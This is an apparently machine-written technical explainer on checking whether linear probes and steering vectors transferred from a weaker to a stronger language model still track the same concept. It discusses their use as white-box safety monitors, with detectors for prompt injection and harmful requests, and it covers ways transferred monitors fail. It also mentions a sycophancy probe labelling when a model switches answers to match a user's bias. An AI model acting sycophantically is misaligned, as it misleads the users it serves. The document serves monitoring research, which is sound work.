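# Validating a transferred probe or steering vector inside the stronger model

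## What is transferred, and what would make it the same concept?

Language models process text as long lists of numbers. Researchers have found that a concept often corresponds to a direction in the space of those numbers. Someone who knows the direction can use it to detect the concept while the model runs or to push the model toward the concept.

A direction found in one model has no meaning in another until it is translated, because each model has its own coordinates, and usually a different number of them. Several research groups have therefore fitted maps between the internal activations of two models and used them to transfer directions, often from a smaller model to a larger one. Here, the weak model is the one in which the direction was found, and the strong model is the more capable one that receives it. Computing the transferred direction is simple, but whether it tracks the same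 concept in the strong model depends on what "the same concept" means.

### Hidden states, probes and steering vectors

The running example is whether a statement is true. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) studied this concept with short statements such as "The Spanish word 'fruta' means 'goat'", which is false. A model splits each statement into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, every token has a vector with several thousand coordinates, called the hidden state or activation. Researchers usually read it at the last token, because by then the model has processed the whole statement.

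A probe is a direction w in the space of hidden states. Its dot product with a hidden state h, written w·h, gives a score for the concept. A good truth probe gives true statements higher scores than false ones. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) describes a flat boundary between true and false statements, with the truth direction perpendicular to it. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a random true statement scores above a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so adding a constant to all of them doesn't change it.

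The simplest way to get a direction is to average the hidden states of the true statements, average those of the false ones, and subtract. This mean difference ignores how widely the hidden states scatter within each group. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared it with probes that correct for the scatter, using three models from different families (LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B) and two concepts, truthfulness and sentiment. On held-out examples, the corrected probes reached AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, while the mean difference reached 0.60 to 0.89.

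A steering vector is a vector added to a model's hidden states as it runs, to change its behavior. The mean difference is a common choice here too. Even within one model, before any transfer, it can steer well but classify poorly. In Gemma, the mean difference for truthfulness separated true from false answers with an AUROC of only about 0.60, yet adding it still shifted the model toward true answers.

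### Why anyone transfers a direction

Training a new probe in the strong model is often better than transferring an old one. If the labelled texts still exist, *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (Alpman and Altun, 2026) recommends running them through the strong model and fitting a new probe, which takes little compute. It reserves transfer for cases where the texts have been deleted, privacy rules prevent sharing them, or an outside vendor owns them.

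Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, put more weight on the work needed to set up a probe. Companies already use probes as safeguards in public products, and a new model can require them to collect labelled hidden states, choose a layer, and fit and validate a probe again. Transfer can remove the need for every step except validation, because a probe that performs well in the weak model may not perform well in the strong one.

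Saving compute is a weaker reason to transfer a single probe than to transfer a larger tool, because a probe takes so little compute to train. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) transferred sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that break hidden states into thousands of features. Fitting the map between two small models took about 1.4 × 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations, compared with 1.2 × 10¹⁷ for training an autoencoder in the larger of the two. Starting from the transferred autoencoder then reduced the compute needed to reach a high-quality one by 30 to 50 percent.

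Sometimes labels for the strong model are missing because they never existed, for instance when the concept concerns the model's own state and nobody has an independent record of it. Transfer is most attractive in this case, but it is also hardest to check.

### Fitting a map on anchor texts

To connect two models, researchers run the same texts through both and record a pair of hidden states for each text, h from the weak model and g from the strong one. These anchor texts need no concept labels. Sadeghi and Becker used sentences from Wikipedia, and Alpman and Altun started with 600 sentences from a question-answering dataset. The task is then to find a matrix F and an offset b such that

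g ≈ Fh + b.

This is the forward map. Fitting the same pairs in the opposite direction gives a reverse map, h ≈ Rg + c. R is not the inverse of F, because F has no inverse when the two models' hidden states differ in length. Even at equal lengths, two separately fitted regressions do not undo each other unless the fit is perfect.

Ridge regression is one way to find F and b. It minimises the squared error over the anchor texts plus a penalty on the size of the entries of F:

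Σ ‖g − Fh − b‖² + α‖F‖².

F has millions of entries, so without the penalty the regression would fit noise. Sadeghi and Becker fitted their maps on 12,800 texts and chose the penalty strength α on another 3,200. The maps explained 48 to 70 percent of the variance in the target hidden states on new neutral text, but only 13 to 47 percent on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment. Chen and colleagues instead trained the forward and reverse maps together, with an extra penalty when mapping a vector forward and back did not recover the original.

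Orthogonal Procrustes is stricter, permitting rotations and reflections but no stretching. *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) uses this method, which it credits to Schönemann (1966), to align a model's hidden states across languages. As the paper describes it, the method first subtracts the average from each set of hidden states, so that both are centred on the origin. It then multiplies the two sets together to get a cross-covariance matrix, which records how each coordinate in one set varies with each coordinate in the other. Singular value decomposition splits this matrix into a rotation, a set of stretches and a second rotation, UΣVᵀ. Removing the stretches leaves UVᵀ, the best-fitting rotation.

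When the models differ in width, the map rotates a shared subspace and drops the rest. The number of anchors also limits what transfers. After centring, 600 anchors determine at most 599 dimensions, while the hidden states in Alpman and Altun's models have between 2,560 and 4,096. Any part of a probe outside those 599 dimensions is lost. The same experiments found that maps that fit the anchors better can transfer probes worse, so a closer fit is not enough to choose a method.

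### Distances to anchors in place of a map

*Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication* (Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues, 2022) compares models without fitting a map between them. It represents each text by the similarity between its hidden state and those of a fixed list of anchor texts in the same model. With 300 anchors, each text gets 300 numbers, and the seventeenth number is the similarity to the seventeenth anchor in every model. A probe trained on the weak model's numbers can therefore be applied to the strong model's without retraining.

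The similarity measure is the cosine of the angle between two hidden states. It stays the same if the whole space rotates, reflects or changes scale. It changes if the space shifts, which is why centring matters, or if some directions stretch more than others. Suppose the first coordinate is ten times as large in the strong model as in the weak one. In the weak model, a hidden state (1, 1) makes an angle of 45 degrees with an anchor at (1, 0). In the strong model the two become (10, 1) and (10, 0), and the angle falls below 6 degrees. Moschella and colleagues list as their core assumption that angles are preserved, but whether this holds depends on the models, and the method does not ensure it.

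Bakker and Louizos applied the idea to probes in language models, using the angle instead of its cosine. Their local version measures angles at one layer. Their global version first joins the hidden states from all layers into one long vector, so there is no need to guess which layers correspond. Preparing a new model takes one pass over the unlabelled anchors. However, a transferred probe sometimes failed where a probe trained in the receiving model easily detected the property. The method is also of little use for steering, because an angle is not a linear function of the hidden state, so a probe on angles does not provide a single direction to add to that state.

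### The two transfer rules

A probe and a steering vector can be identical vectors in the weak model and still need to be transferred to the strong model in different ways.

Adding a steering vector v moves the weak model's hidden state from h to h + v. The forward map sends these two points to Fh + b and F(h + v) + b. The offset b cancels in their difference, so the displacement in the strong model is Fv.

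A probe takes in a hidden state and returns a number, and in the strong model the hidden state it has to work on is g. The reverse map turns g into an estimate of h, to which the old probe applies:

w·h ≈ w·(Rg + c) = (Rᵀw)·g + w·c.

The transferred probe is therefore Rᵀw, where Rᵀ is the transpose of R (R with its rows and columns swapped). The constant w·c shifts all scores equally, so it doesn't change AUROC, although a fixed alarm threshold would need adjusting. Chen and colleagues gave both rules in 2025, and Sadeghi and Becker call them the steering law and the probe law.

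A small example shows how far apart the two can end up. Let the hidden states have two coordinates, and let F be diag(10, 1), which multiplies the first coordinate by ten and leaves the second alone. The exact reverse map is diag(0.1, 1), which is its own transpose. Now take the vector (1, 1). As a steering vector it becomes (10, 1). As a probe it becomes (0.1, 1). The cosine between the two results is 2 / (√101 × √1.01), or about 0.2, which is an angle of nearly 80 degrees. Here is what each does as a probe on two texts:

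| Weak model's hidden state | Strong model's hidden state | Score in the weak model, probe (1, 1) | Score in the strong model, probe (0.1, 1) | Score in the strong model, probe (10, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 2) | (30, 2) | 5 | 5 | 302 |
| (2, 4) | (20, 4) | 6 | 6 | 204 |

Transferring the probe with the probe rule reproduces the original scores. Transferring it with the steering rule ranks the two texts in the wrong order, because the stretched coordinate outweighs the other one. Using the probe rule for a steering vector is just as bad. Adding (0.1, 1) to the strong model's hidden state is equivalent to adding (0.01, 1) in the weak model, so the push along the first coordinate almost disappears.

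*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) gives the general reason. A model's internal coordinates are arbitrary, because multiplying the hidden states by any invertible matrix and undoing the change in the layers that follow leaves the outputs the same. This change multiplies displacements by the matrix, and it multiplies directions that read the hidden state by the transpose of the matrix's inverse. Only the dot product of a reading direction with a displacement stays fixed. In the example, this product is 1 + 1 = 2 in the weak model and 0.1 × 10 + 1 × 1 = 2 in the strong one. A rotation equals the transpose of its inverse, so the two rules are the same for rotations, which is why people who work with Procrustes maps need only one.

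With ridge maps, the choice of rule makes a large difference in real models. Sadeghi and Becker deliberately sent probes through the forward map, which is the wrong rule for probes. In the four transfers into Gemma, these probes kept between −10 and 17 percent of the above-chance AUROC of Gemma's own probe, so they performed roughly at chance. Probes sent by the correct rule kept most of that AUROC. The wrong rule did less damage in transfers into the other two models. This fits what they found about mean differences. When used as a probe, a mean difference sent through the forward map works about as well as the receiving model's own mean difference, and Gemma's hardly works at all. Anyone who sees a transferred probe fail should check the rule before concluding that the strong model lacks the concept.

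### The linear representation transferability hypothesis

Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, proposed conditions under which a linear map between two models should exist. Under their hypothesis, if two models share a tokenizer (the component that cuts text into tokens) and learned from the same data, then for some pair of layers, a matrix plus an offset approximately maps one model's hidden states to the other's, for all inputs of the kind the data covers. They assume that a universal set of features underlies the learning task and that each model builds its hidden states from a compressed version of this set, so a linear map can take one compressed version to another.

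The argument requires both models to activate the same features with the same strength on the same text. That is plausible for grammar or topic, and least plausible where the strong model has learned something that the weak one has not. If g exactly equalled Fh + b for every input, the strong model's hidden state at that layer would contain no information that the weak model's lacked. Whatever makes the strong model stronger must therefore be in the approximation error or in other layers. Chen and colleagues note a related limit on features transferred from a smaller model, which occupy no more dimensions than that model has. They suggest that larger models may use their additional dimensions for increasingly specific meanings.

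Bello and colleagues leave several questions open, some deliberately. The map need not be unique, especially when the strong model is wider. They put no bound on the error, and their only guidance on layers is to pair those at similar relative depth. They do not know how large the size gap can be before the relation fails, and ask whether a model with 100 million parameters could steer one with 70 billion. Their hypothesis does not cover models from different families, although Sadeghi and Becker, and also Alpman and Altun, have since fitted usable maps between families. There is still no theory of when the relation should hold.

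They transferred steering vectors as Fv + b, but by the derivation above the offset b should cancel. Keeping it adds b to every steering vector, whatever the concept, and would do so even if v were zero.

Their direct evidence for shared features is also thin. They took 16,384 feature vectors from an autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B, predicted them linearly from the corresponding vectors for Gemma-2-9B, and treated a total error of about 114 as small. If each feature vector has length one, as is common, predicting zero for every vector would give an error of 128, and replacing the 9B vectors with random noise would give about 113. They report much larger errors for random matrices, but that comparison depends on how large the random entries are. The steering experiments are better evidence for the hypothesis.

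### Three claims inside "the same concept"

The claim that a transferred truth probe tracks the same concept in the strong model could mean that the probe's direction predicts which statements are true, that the strong model uses the direction to produce its output, or that the direction follows the strong model's own state, including on statements where the two models differ. Each of these can hold when the others don't.

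Prediction is the easiest to test, by running statements with known labels through the strong model, scoring them with the transferred probe and computing the AUROC. A high AUROC shows that the strong model's activations contain information that predicts the labels, but not much more. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, notes that researchers have sometimes taken good probing performance to reveal how a model achieves its behaviour, and cautions that the implications of such performance are less obvious. If the true statements in a dataset happen to use more common words, a probe that detects common words will score well without detecting truth.

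Testing whether a model uses a concept requires an intervention. Marks and Tegmark scaled their truth direction so that, by the probe's own measure, adding it turned the average false statement into the average true one. They then added it to the hidden states of false statements and checked whether the model went on to label them as true. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) instead removes a property from the hidden state, leaves the rest as intact as possible, and examines how the model's predictions change. Removal tests reliance more directly, because adding a direction can change the model's output even if the model hardly relies on that direction without intervention. However, a model may intertwine several properties in its encoding, so removing one can damage another.

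For a monitor, the claim about the model's own state often matters most, but ordinary labels provide little evidence about it. Whether "fruta" means "goat" is a fact about Spanish, so the label is the same whichever model reads the sentence. Alpman and Altun distinguish such labels, which depend only on the input, from labels that depend on the model. In their sycophancy task, the label records whether the receiving model switches its answer to match the user's bias, so the same prompt can have different labels for different models. Bakker and Louizos make a similar distinction by training some probes to predict the correct answer to a question and others to predict the answer the model will pick.

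When the strong model mistakes a false statement for a true one, a truth direction that follows the model's state should give that statement a high score, which lowers its measured accuracy against the correct labels. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses related criteria from the philosopher Harding, under which a hidden state represents a property only if the system uses the information and the state could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property. The paper rejects the second condition, arguing that misrepresentation alone explains nothing. Whichever definition is right, the model's errors are useful for validation because a direction that follows the model's state and one that follows the truth of the text give different answers on those items.

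Testing this claim therefore requires a disagreement set, meaning items on which the two models differ in the property the probe is supposed to read. A transferred probe estimates the weak model's hidden state from the strong model's and applies the old probe to the estimate. If the reverse map used for this estimate were perfect, the transferred probe would give every statement the same score the original probe gave it in the weak model, including the mistakes. It would be as accurate as the original but would reveal nothing about where the strong model differs. To follow the strong model, the transferred probe needs a map that reproduces the weak model's state where the models agree but not where they differ. Accuracy on the anchor texts cannot show whether the map does this, and neither can accuracy on a test set where both models are right.

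## How well does the transferred probe predict known labels?

Of the three claims, prediction is the one that ordinary labelled data can test. For the truth probe, the test goes like this:

1. Build the probe in the weak model from labelled statements, carry it into the strong model with the probe rule, and freeze it. From then on, nobody may refit it, flip its sign or move it to another layer using labels from the strong model.
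2. Run new labelled statements through the strong model, score their hidden states with the transferred probe, and compute the AUROC.
3. Train a native probe, meaning one built from the strong model's own hidden states, and compute its AUROC on the same statements.

The last step matters because an AUROC of 0.80 is excellent if the best native probe reaches 0.81 and poor if it reaches 0.97.

Whether the probe is frozen also matters. Chen and colleagues transferred probes from Pythia-70M to Pythia-160M, two small models from one family, and averaged the results over eight classification datasets. A probe retrained on the transferred autoencoder features almost matched a native one, but the retraining used labelled activations from the larger model, so the frozen probes are the real test of transfer. A frozen probe on the whole hidden state still came close to the native probe's accuracy.

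The test statements also have to be new. TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, lists several true and false answers per question, so Sadeghi and Becker split it by question. They built probes on 408 questions and tested them on the 2,938 answers to the other 409. They chose how strongly to correct the weak model's probe for scatter by which strength worked best for the native probe. That choice required strong-model labels, so the test has a small leak, but it probably matters little because transferred probes also did well at neighbouring strengths.

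### Retention, and why it looks better near the ceiling

Sadeghi and Becker summarise the comparison as the share of the native probe's above-chance AUROC that the transferred probe keeps:

retention = (transferred AUROC − 0.5) / (native AUROC − 0.5).

Suppose the native probe reaches an AUROC of 0.97 and the transferred probe reaches 0.90. The transferred probe then ranks 10 percent of true–false pairs in the wrong order, compared with 3 percent for the native probe. Retention is 0.40 / 0.47, or 85 percent, which can make this loss look modest.

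The trouble is that AUROC cannot exceed 1, so near the top even a large change in how well a probe separates the two groups barely moves it. The measure d′ removes this compression. It is the distance between the average score of the true statements and that of the false ones, in units of the standard deviation within each group. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, then

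AUROC = Φ(d′/√2), so d′ = √2 · Φ⁻¹(AUROC),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. In the example, d′ falls from 2.66 to 1.81, so the transferred probe keeps 68 percent of the separation. Had the native AUROC been 0.70, the same proportional loss of d′ would have brought it down to 0.64, and retention would have been 70 percent. The same loss thus gives a higher retention when the native probe is better. Since d′ comes from the same two AUROCs and rests on the bell-curve assumption, it adds no new evidence, but it allows fairer comparisons between easy and hard tasks.

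Retention also depends on which native probe is used as the denominator. On TruthfulQA, the mean difference that Alpman and Altun transferred reached an AUROC of 0.82. Its margin above chance is 86 percent of a native mean difference's, but only 74 percent of a native logistic regression's. Retention can exceed 100 percent if the native probe is bad. Sadeghi and Becker got ratios above 2 when they transferred sentiment mean differences into Gemma, whose own mean difference reached only 0.63. Anyone measuring how much performance is lost in transfer should compare with the best native probe they can train.

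### What the experiments found

Sadeghi and Becker transferred probes for truthfulness and sentiment in both directions between each pair of their three models, for a total of twelve transfers. The transferred probes had AUROCs of roughly 0.87 to 0.94, against 0.96 to 0.98 for native probes. Retention was between 81 and 91 percent, but the native probes were close to the ceiling, and on the d′ scale retention was 65 to 79 percent. With only three models, a quirk of one affects several of the twelve results, so they are not independent.

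Alpman and Altun report higher figures for properties of the input, such as whether a request is harmful. The table shows their results for four Qwen and Gemma models and those of Bakker and Louizos, who used relative representations. The last column gives the two AUROCs in each row as d′. Retention in the first four rows is a median over model pairs, so it differs slightly from the ratio of the AUROCs shown.

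| Study | What the probe predicts | Native AUROC | Transferred AUROC | Retention | Share of d′ kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpman and Altun | Harmful or harmless request | 0.980 | 0.978 | 99.5% | 98% |
| Alpman and Altun | Unsafe prompt or safe lookalike | 0.976 | 0.970 | 98.8% | 95% |
| Alpman and Altun | Hard or easy maths problem | 0.787 | 0.776 | 94.6% | 95% |
| Alpman and Altun | True or false answer (TruthfulQA) | 0.873 | 0.824 | 85.6% | 82% |
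| Bakker and Louizos | Correct option (MMLU) | 0.962 | 0.959 | 99% | 98% |
| Bakker and Louizos | Correct option (TruthfulQA) | 0.891 | 0.725 | 58% | 49% |
| Bakker and Louizos | Whether the model's maths solution will be right | 0.818 | 0.752 | 79% | 75% |
| Bakker and Louizos | Correct option (MMLU), from a 1B to a 70B Llama | 0.960 | 0.948 | 97% | 93% |

In both studies, truthfulness transfers worst among the properties of the text. This is unfortunate because it is also the concept people most want to probe for in a stronger model.

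Most of this evidence is of little use for judging transfer to a much more capable model. Alpman and Altun's models have 4 to 12 billion parameters, Sadeghi and Becker's have 8 to 12 billion, and both studies average their results over transfers in both directions. The exception is Bakker and Louizos's transfer from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to one with 70 billion. They used MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, with only options A and B for each question. The probe had to predict the correct letter from the model's activations just before the model answered.

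The result of 0.948 is impressive, but surprisingly, a native probe in the 1B model reached only 0.682. A likely explanation is that the probe mostly detects the letter the model is about to choose, which is often wrong in the 1B model but usually right in the 70B model. Bakker and Louizos's probes for the chosen letter transferred almost perfectly among their six main models, with average AUROCs of 0.970 to 1.000. If this explanation is right, the 1B-to-70B result shows excellent transfer of the concept "about to answer B" rather than "B is correct".

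### Choices that change the score

Alpman and Altun also ran Bakker and Louizos's method on their own tasks and got a median retention of 52 percent. Bakker and Louizos report averages of at least 85 percent, after using labels from other models to pick a good source probe. They drew their anchor texts from each task's training data, while Alpman and Altun used general question-answering text. This difference probably explains part of the gap, because anchors from the task also improved Alpman and Altun's own Procrustes method. Its AUROC on TruthfulQA rose from 0.81 to 0.86, although some of that gain came from the anchors sharing the test's question template.

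The choice of layer can matter even more. When Alpman and Altun read the hidden states halfway through the models instead of 60 percent of the way, TruthfulQA retention in the original twelve pairs fell from 86 to 59 percent. Retention on the other three tasks hardly fell.

Accuracy in the weak model is a poor guide to which probe will transfer well. Alpman and Altun varied how strongly the TruthfulQA probe corrected for scatter. After transfer, the probe kept 28 percent of the native AUROC above chance with almost full correction, and 86 percent with no correction, which is the mean difference. With a strongly corrected probe, increasing the labelled examples from 30 to 300 raised native AUROC from 0.83 to 0.89 but lowered transferred AUROC from 0.72 to 0.62.

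They attribute this to the correction for scatter, which puts weight on directions along which the hidden states vary little. Those directions match poorly between models. High-variance directions matched better in all 30 of their model pairs, so they recommend the mean difference. It would have failed in Sadeghi and Becker's experiments, where Gemma's mean difference barely separated true from false and a corrected probe transferred well. The two studies used different models, prompt formats and maps, so neither choice is a safe default.

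### How many labels is a transferred probe worth?

Alpman and Altun trained native probes on small numbers of labelled examples to estimate how many the best one needed to match the transferred probe. It needed at most 4 labels for unsafe prompts, 19 for harmful requests, 21 for TruthfulQA and 57 for maths difficulty. Another run gave about 6, 28, 13 and 53. These figures are rough because small training samples vary a lot and the calculation interpolates between a few sample sizes.

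A labelled set large enough to test a transferred probe convincingly is usually large enough to make that probe unnecessary. With 30 true and 30 false statements and a measured AUROC of 0.80, the standard approximation for sampling error gives a 95 percent interval of about 0.11 either way, which is too wide to tell a good transfer from a mediocre one. Yet 64 labels were enough to train a native probe that at least matched the transferred one on all four tasks. Testing with labels is still useful when they cover an easier or related concept and the tester wants to know whether the map works before trusting it on a concept without labels.

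### Controls

A transferred probe can reach a high AUROC even if the concept did not transfer. The easiest check is to compare it with a classifier that has access to the text but to neither model. Alpman and Altun used two such classifiers, one based on word counts and one on a small sentence-embedding model. For detecting prompt injections, which are instructions planted in a text to hijack a model, both reached 0.996 on the main dataset, slightly above the transferred probe's 0.990. The probe's score there is therefore no evidence that it detects more than wording. On JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests and harmless counterparts, the text classifiers reached only 0.76, compared with 0.95 for the transferred probe. The text classifiers also raised false alarms on 22 and 43 percent of 100 harmless prompts that contained suspicious words, while the transferred probe raised none.

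Even text length can predict a label, and Alpman and Altun discarded early versions of their datasets for this reason. In their maths task, length alone still scored about 0.60 to 0.63 after they had matched the hard and easy problems, so length may explain part of the gap between 0.5 and the transferred probe's 0.78. Beating simple text classifiers rules out only simple cues such as length.

Random source directions show how well a transferred vector can separate the classes because of the map and the dataset alone. The tester draws a few hundred random vectors in the weak model, transfers each by the same rule, and uses them to score the same statements. Their average AUROC will be close to 0.5, since the sign of a random vector is arbitrary, but individual AUROCs can be far from 0.5. Hidden states vary much more along some directions than others. If the labels correlate with one of the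 dominant directions, many random vectors will separate the classes fairly well, some with the sign reversed. A transferred probe should therefore have a higher AUROC than nearly all of the random vectors, rather than just exceed 0.5.

Shuffling the labels in the weak model and recomputing the mean difference gives a harder baseline to beat, because the resulting vector stays among the directions along which real texts vary. Sadeghi and Becker built such a baseline, but used it to judge the angles between directions. Chen and colleagues found that their transferred autoencoder features did better than random ones on most datasets. Bakker and Louizos left out the shared coordinates and ran a probe from one model unchanged in the other, which was possible because Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B have hidden states of equal length. That probe scored at chance, while probes on relative representations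 transferred well.

Another useful control is to send the probe through the map meant for steering vectors, which is the wrong rule for a probe, but a good score does not confirm that the tester used the right rule. In Gemma the wrong rule ruins the probe, as described earlier. In the eight transfers into LLaMA and Qwen, the probe still kept 62 to 87 percent of the native AUROC above chance under the wrong rule. For truthfulness from Gemma to Qwen, it kept 87 percent with the wrong rule and 89 percent with the right one.

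The last control comes from Hewitt and Liang's *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They gave each word an arbitrary label, so that a probe could learn the task only by memorising words. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on this control task. A transferred probe may carry over what it memorised in the weak model, even though it is frozen and can't memorise anything in the strong one. To test for this with statements about cities, one could assign each city "heads" or "tails" at random, train a probe for that label in the weak model, transfer it, and score new statements about the same cities. If this probe also does well, the map preserves the identity of cities, and part of a truth probe's score on familiar cities may come from memorising them.

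### When transferred probes fail

Bakker and Louizos report two clear failures. In one, probes had to predict whether a model's solution to a maths problem would be correct, using the model's activations averaged over the first 128 tokens it wrote. This label depends on the model's own behaviour. Transfer worked reasonably well among the four models they used to develop the method, but in GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, the transferred probes scored 0.524 to 0.531, close to guessing. Native probes scored 0.785 to 0.787, so the activations did contain the information.

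The failure is specific to this task. Probes for the correct option in trivia questions transferred into GPT-OSS-20B with an average AUROC of 0.944. Bakker and Louizos note that GPT-OSS-20B was the only mixture-of-experts model in the maths transfer tests, meaning that each token passes through only some of its subnetworks, but they cannot separate the effect of this from that of other differences. GPT-OSS-20B also writes out its reasoning before it gives a solution, so its first 128 tokens may be a different kind of text from the probe's training data.

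Their safety probes also did badly in GPT-OSS-20B on one dataset, with an AUROC of 0.575, but that estimate is very imprecise, with a standard error of 0.126. Only 1.5 percent of the model's answers were unsafe, or about three in a test set of 200. Because so few positive examples can make an AUROC unreliable, it is worth counting them before trying to explain a low score.

The other clear failure is TruthfulQA in Llama-3.2-3B, where probes from all five other models scored near chance while the native probe remained strong. Llama-3.2-3B was also the least accurate of the six models on TruthfulQA. Across tasks, probes for the correct option transferred better into models that answered more accurately.

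That pattern fits the explanation suggested above for the 1B-to-70B result. A probe that detected only the letter the model is about to choose would have an AUROC roughly equal to the model's accuracy. On TruthfulQA, the six models averaged 69 percent accuracy, and the transferred probes had an average AUROC of 0.725. Such a probe would fail in a model that often picks the wrong letter, while a native probe could still find information about the correct answer that the model doesn't use. Probes for the chosen letter did transfer into Llama-3.2-3B. They averaged 0.970 over the six models, so this model's figure must have been at least 0.82. This evidence doesn't prove the explanation, but scoring the transferred probe on only the questions that the model answers wrongly would test it directly.

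The TruthfulQA problem affects more than one model. The overall average is 0.725, so if Llama-3.2-3B scored about 0.50, the other five models must have averaged about 0.77. That is still well below the native average of 0.891.

In both clear failures, the strong native probe shows that the concept was present and that the transfer was at fault. Someone without a native probe would have seen only the chance-level score and could easily have concluded that the concept was absent. A transferred probe works only if the weak model's probe captures the concept, the map preserves that direction, the layers correspond, and the strong model encodes the concept in a way that a single direction can detect. A low score means that at least one of these conditions failed, but it doesn't show which. The wrong transfer rule, a layer slightly too early, or anchors from an unrelated domain can each lower the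 score without any change in the strong model.

Even if a native probe performs poorly, the concept may still be present at that layer, because another kind of probe may detect it. In Gemma, the corrected probe succeeded at the same layer where the mean-difference probe nearly failed.

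## What does agreement with a probe trained in the strong model show?

If labels exist for the strong model, a tester can train a probe in that model (a native probe) and check whether the transferred probe agrees with it. The two probes can agree in at least four senses, and they may agree in one but not another.

| Measure | What it compares | Where it needs concept labels |
|---|---|---|
| Map fit | Mapped hidden states with the actual ones, on anchor texts | Nowhere |
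| Cosine | The transferred direction with the native one | To build the native direction |
| Score correlation | The two probes' scores on the same texts | To build the native probe, but not for the texts it scores |
| Equal accuracy | The two probes' AUROCs | To build the native probe and to test both |

### Cosine and score correlation

The cosine depends only on the two directions. The correlation of their scores also depends on how the hidden states vary. Suppose the hidden states have two uncorrelated coordinates with variances 100 and 1, and compare the directions (1, 3) and (1, −3). Their dot product is 1 − 9 = −8 and each has squared length 10, so the cosine is −0.8. For the scores, each coordinate counts in proportion to its variance:

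covariance of the scores = 100 · 1 · 1 + 1 · 3 · (−3) = 91

variance of each score = 100 · 1² + 1 · 3² = 109

correlation = 91 / 109 ≈ 0.83.

The two directions point almost opposite ways, but as probes they rank most texts similarly because nearly all the variation is in the coordinate where they agree. Conversely, the directions (0.2, 1) and (−0.2, 1) have a cosine of 0.92, but their scores correlate at −0.6.

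In general, if Σ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states, the scores of directions u and v correlate at

uᵀΣv / √(uᵀΣu · vᵀΣv).

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) calls this the Mahalanobis cosine similarity and explains why it matters in language models. The hidden states in that study had 8,192 coordinates but an effective dimensionality below 100. They therefore barely vary along thousands of directions, and those directions can add noise to the plain cosine while hardly affecting any score.

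In *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026) tested how well each measure predicts a probe's performance on a new dataset. They trained a probe on one dataset, measured its AUROC on a second dataset in the same model, and compared the probe with a reference probe trained on the second dataset. Across 24 datasets and three models, the score correlation predicted the first probe's AUROC almost linearly, with an R² of at least 0.93 in every condition. For the plain cosine, R² was as low as 0.06.

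The paper's own theory makes the result less surprising. The reference probes separated the two classes in their training data by more than 20 standard deviations, so a reference score was practically the label. Correlating with such a score is much the same as correlating with the label, which is another way of measuring accuracy. With mean differences as references instead, R² dropped to 0.79. A high correlation with an excellent native probe therefore adds little evidence beyond a high AUROC.

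The correlation between two truth probes' scores within each class is more informative about whether they detect the same thing than the correlation across both classes. If two probes each have a d′ of 3 (an AUROC of 0.98) and their errors are completely independent, their scores still correlate at 0.69 over equal numbers of true and false statements, because both follow the label. Among the true statements alone, or the false ones alone, the correlation would be zero.

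The sign of the correlation matters as well. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) compares models by scoring matched samples along each model's own classifier direction and taking the absolute value of the correlation. That is reasonable for testing whether two models are organised alike, but in validation it would hide a serious failure, because a truth probe with its sign reversed would get a high absolute correlation while scoring false statements above true ones.

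### Probe weights and activation patterns

A cosine can also be low because it compares two different kinds of vector. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) describes this problem for brain recordings. In its simplest example, one sensor records the signal of interest plus a heartbeat, and another records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second sensor from the first recovers the signal best, so the weights are (1, −1). But the signal is present only in the first sensor, so the pattern it leaves in the recordings is (1, 0).

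In another of their examples, two classes differ only in the first sensor, yet the best weights are proportional to (1, 2). The uninformative second sensor gets twice the weight because its noise is correlated with the first sensor's. Multiplying the weights by the within-class covariance matrix turns them back into the pattern. That matrix has rows (1.02, −0.30) and (−0.30, 0.15), so (1, 2) becomes (0.42, 0), which points along the first sensor.

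The same holds for probes in language models. A probe fully corrected for scatter is a set of weights, and the mean difference is the matching pattern. Sadeghi and Becker show that multiplying this probe by the covariance matrix gives the mean difference, up to scale.

The two vectors can be far apart even in a single model. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) compared them for 150 probes in LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The median cosine between a probe's weights and its pattern was only 0.30 in LLaMA and 0.23 in Qwen, while the median cosine between the pattern and the mean difference was 0.99. In Sadeghi and Becker's three models, the cosine between a scatter-corrected probe and the mean difference for the same concept was 0.25 to 0.46.

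A cosine of 0.3 between a transferred probe and the strong model's mean difference may be as high as the cosine for the strong model's own probe. To make the comparison fair, the tester can multiply the transferred probe by the covariance matrix of the strong model's hidden states, which can be computed without labels, and compare the result with the mean difference.

### Low cosine with little loss of accuracy

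Alpman and Altun found an extreme case in MATH-500, their set of hard and easy maths problems. The transferred mean difference had a cosine similarity of only about 0.13 with the native one, but it kept about 95 percent of the native one's above-chance AUROC.

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, found a milder case that involved no map. He trained probes for unsafe requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to versions of those models that developers had trained further. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one rotated by 17 to 35 degrees (cosines of 0.96 to 0.82). The probes' AUROC changed by at most 0.027 on the prompt set that supplied the training data and at most 0.053 on prompts from other benchmarks. The size of the rotation did not predict the size of this change.

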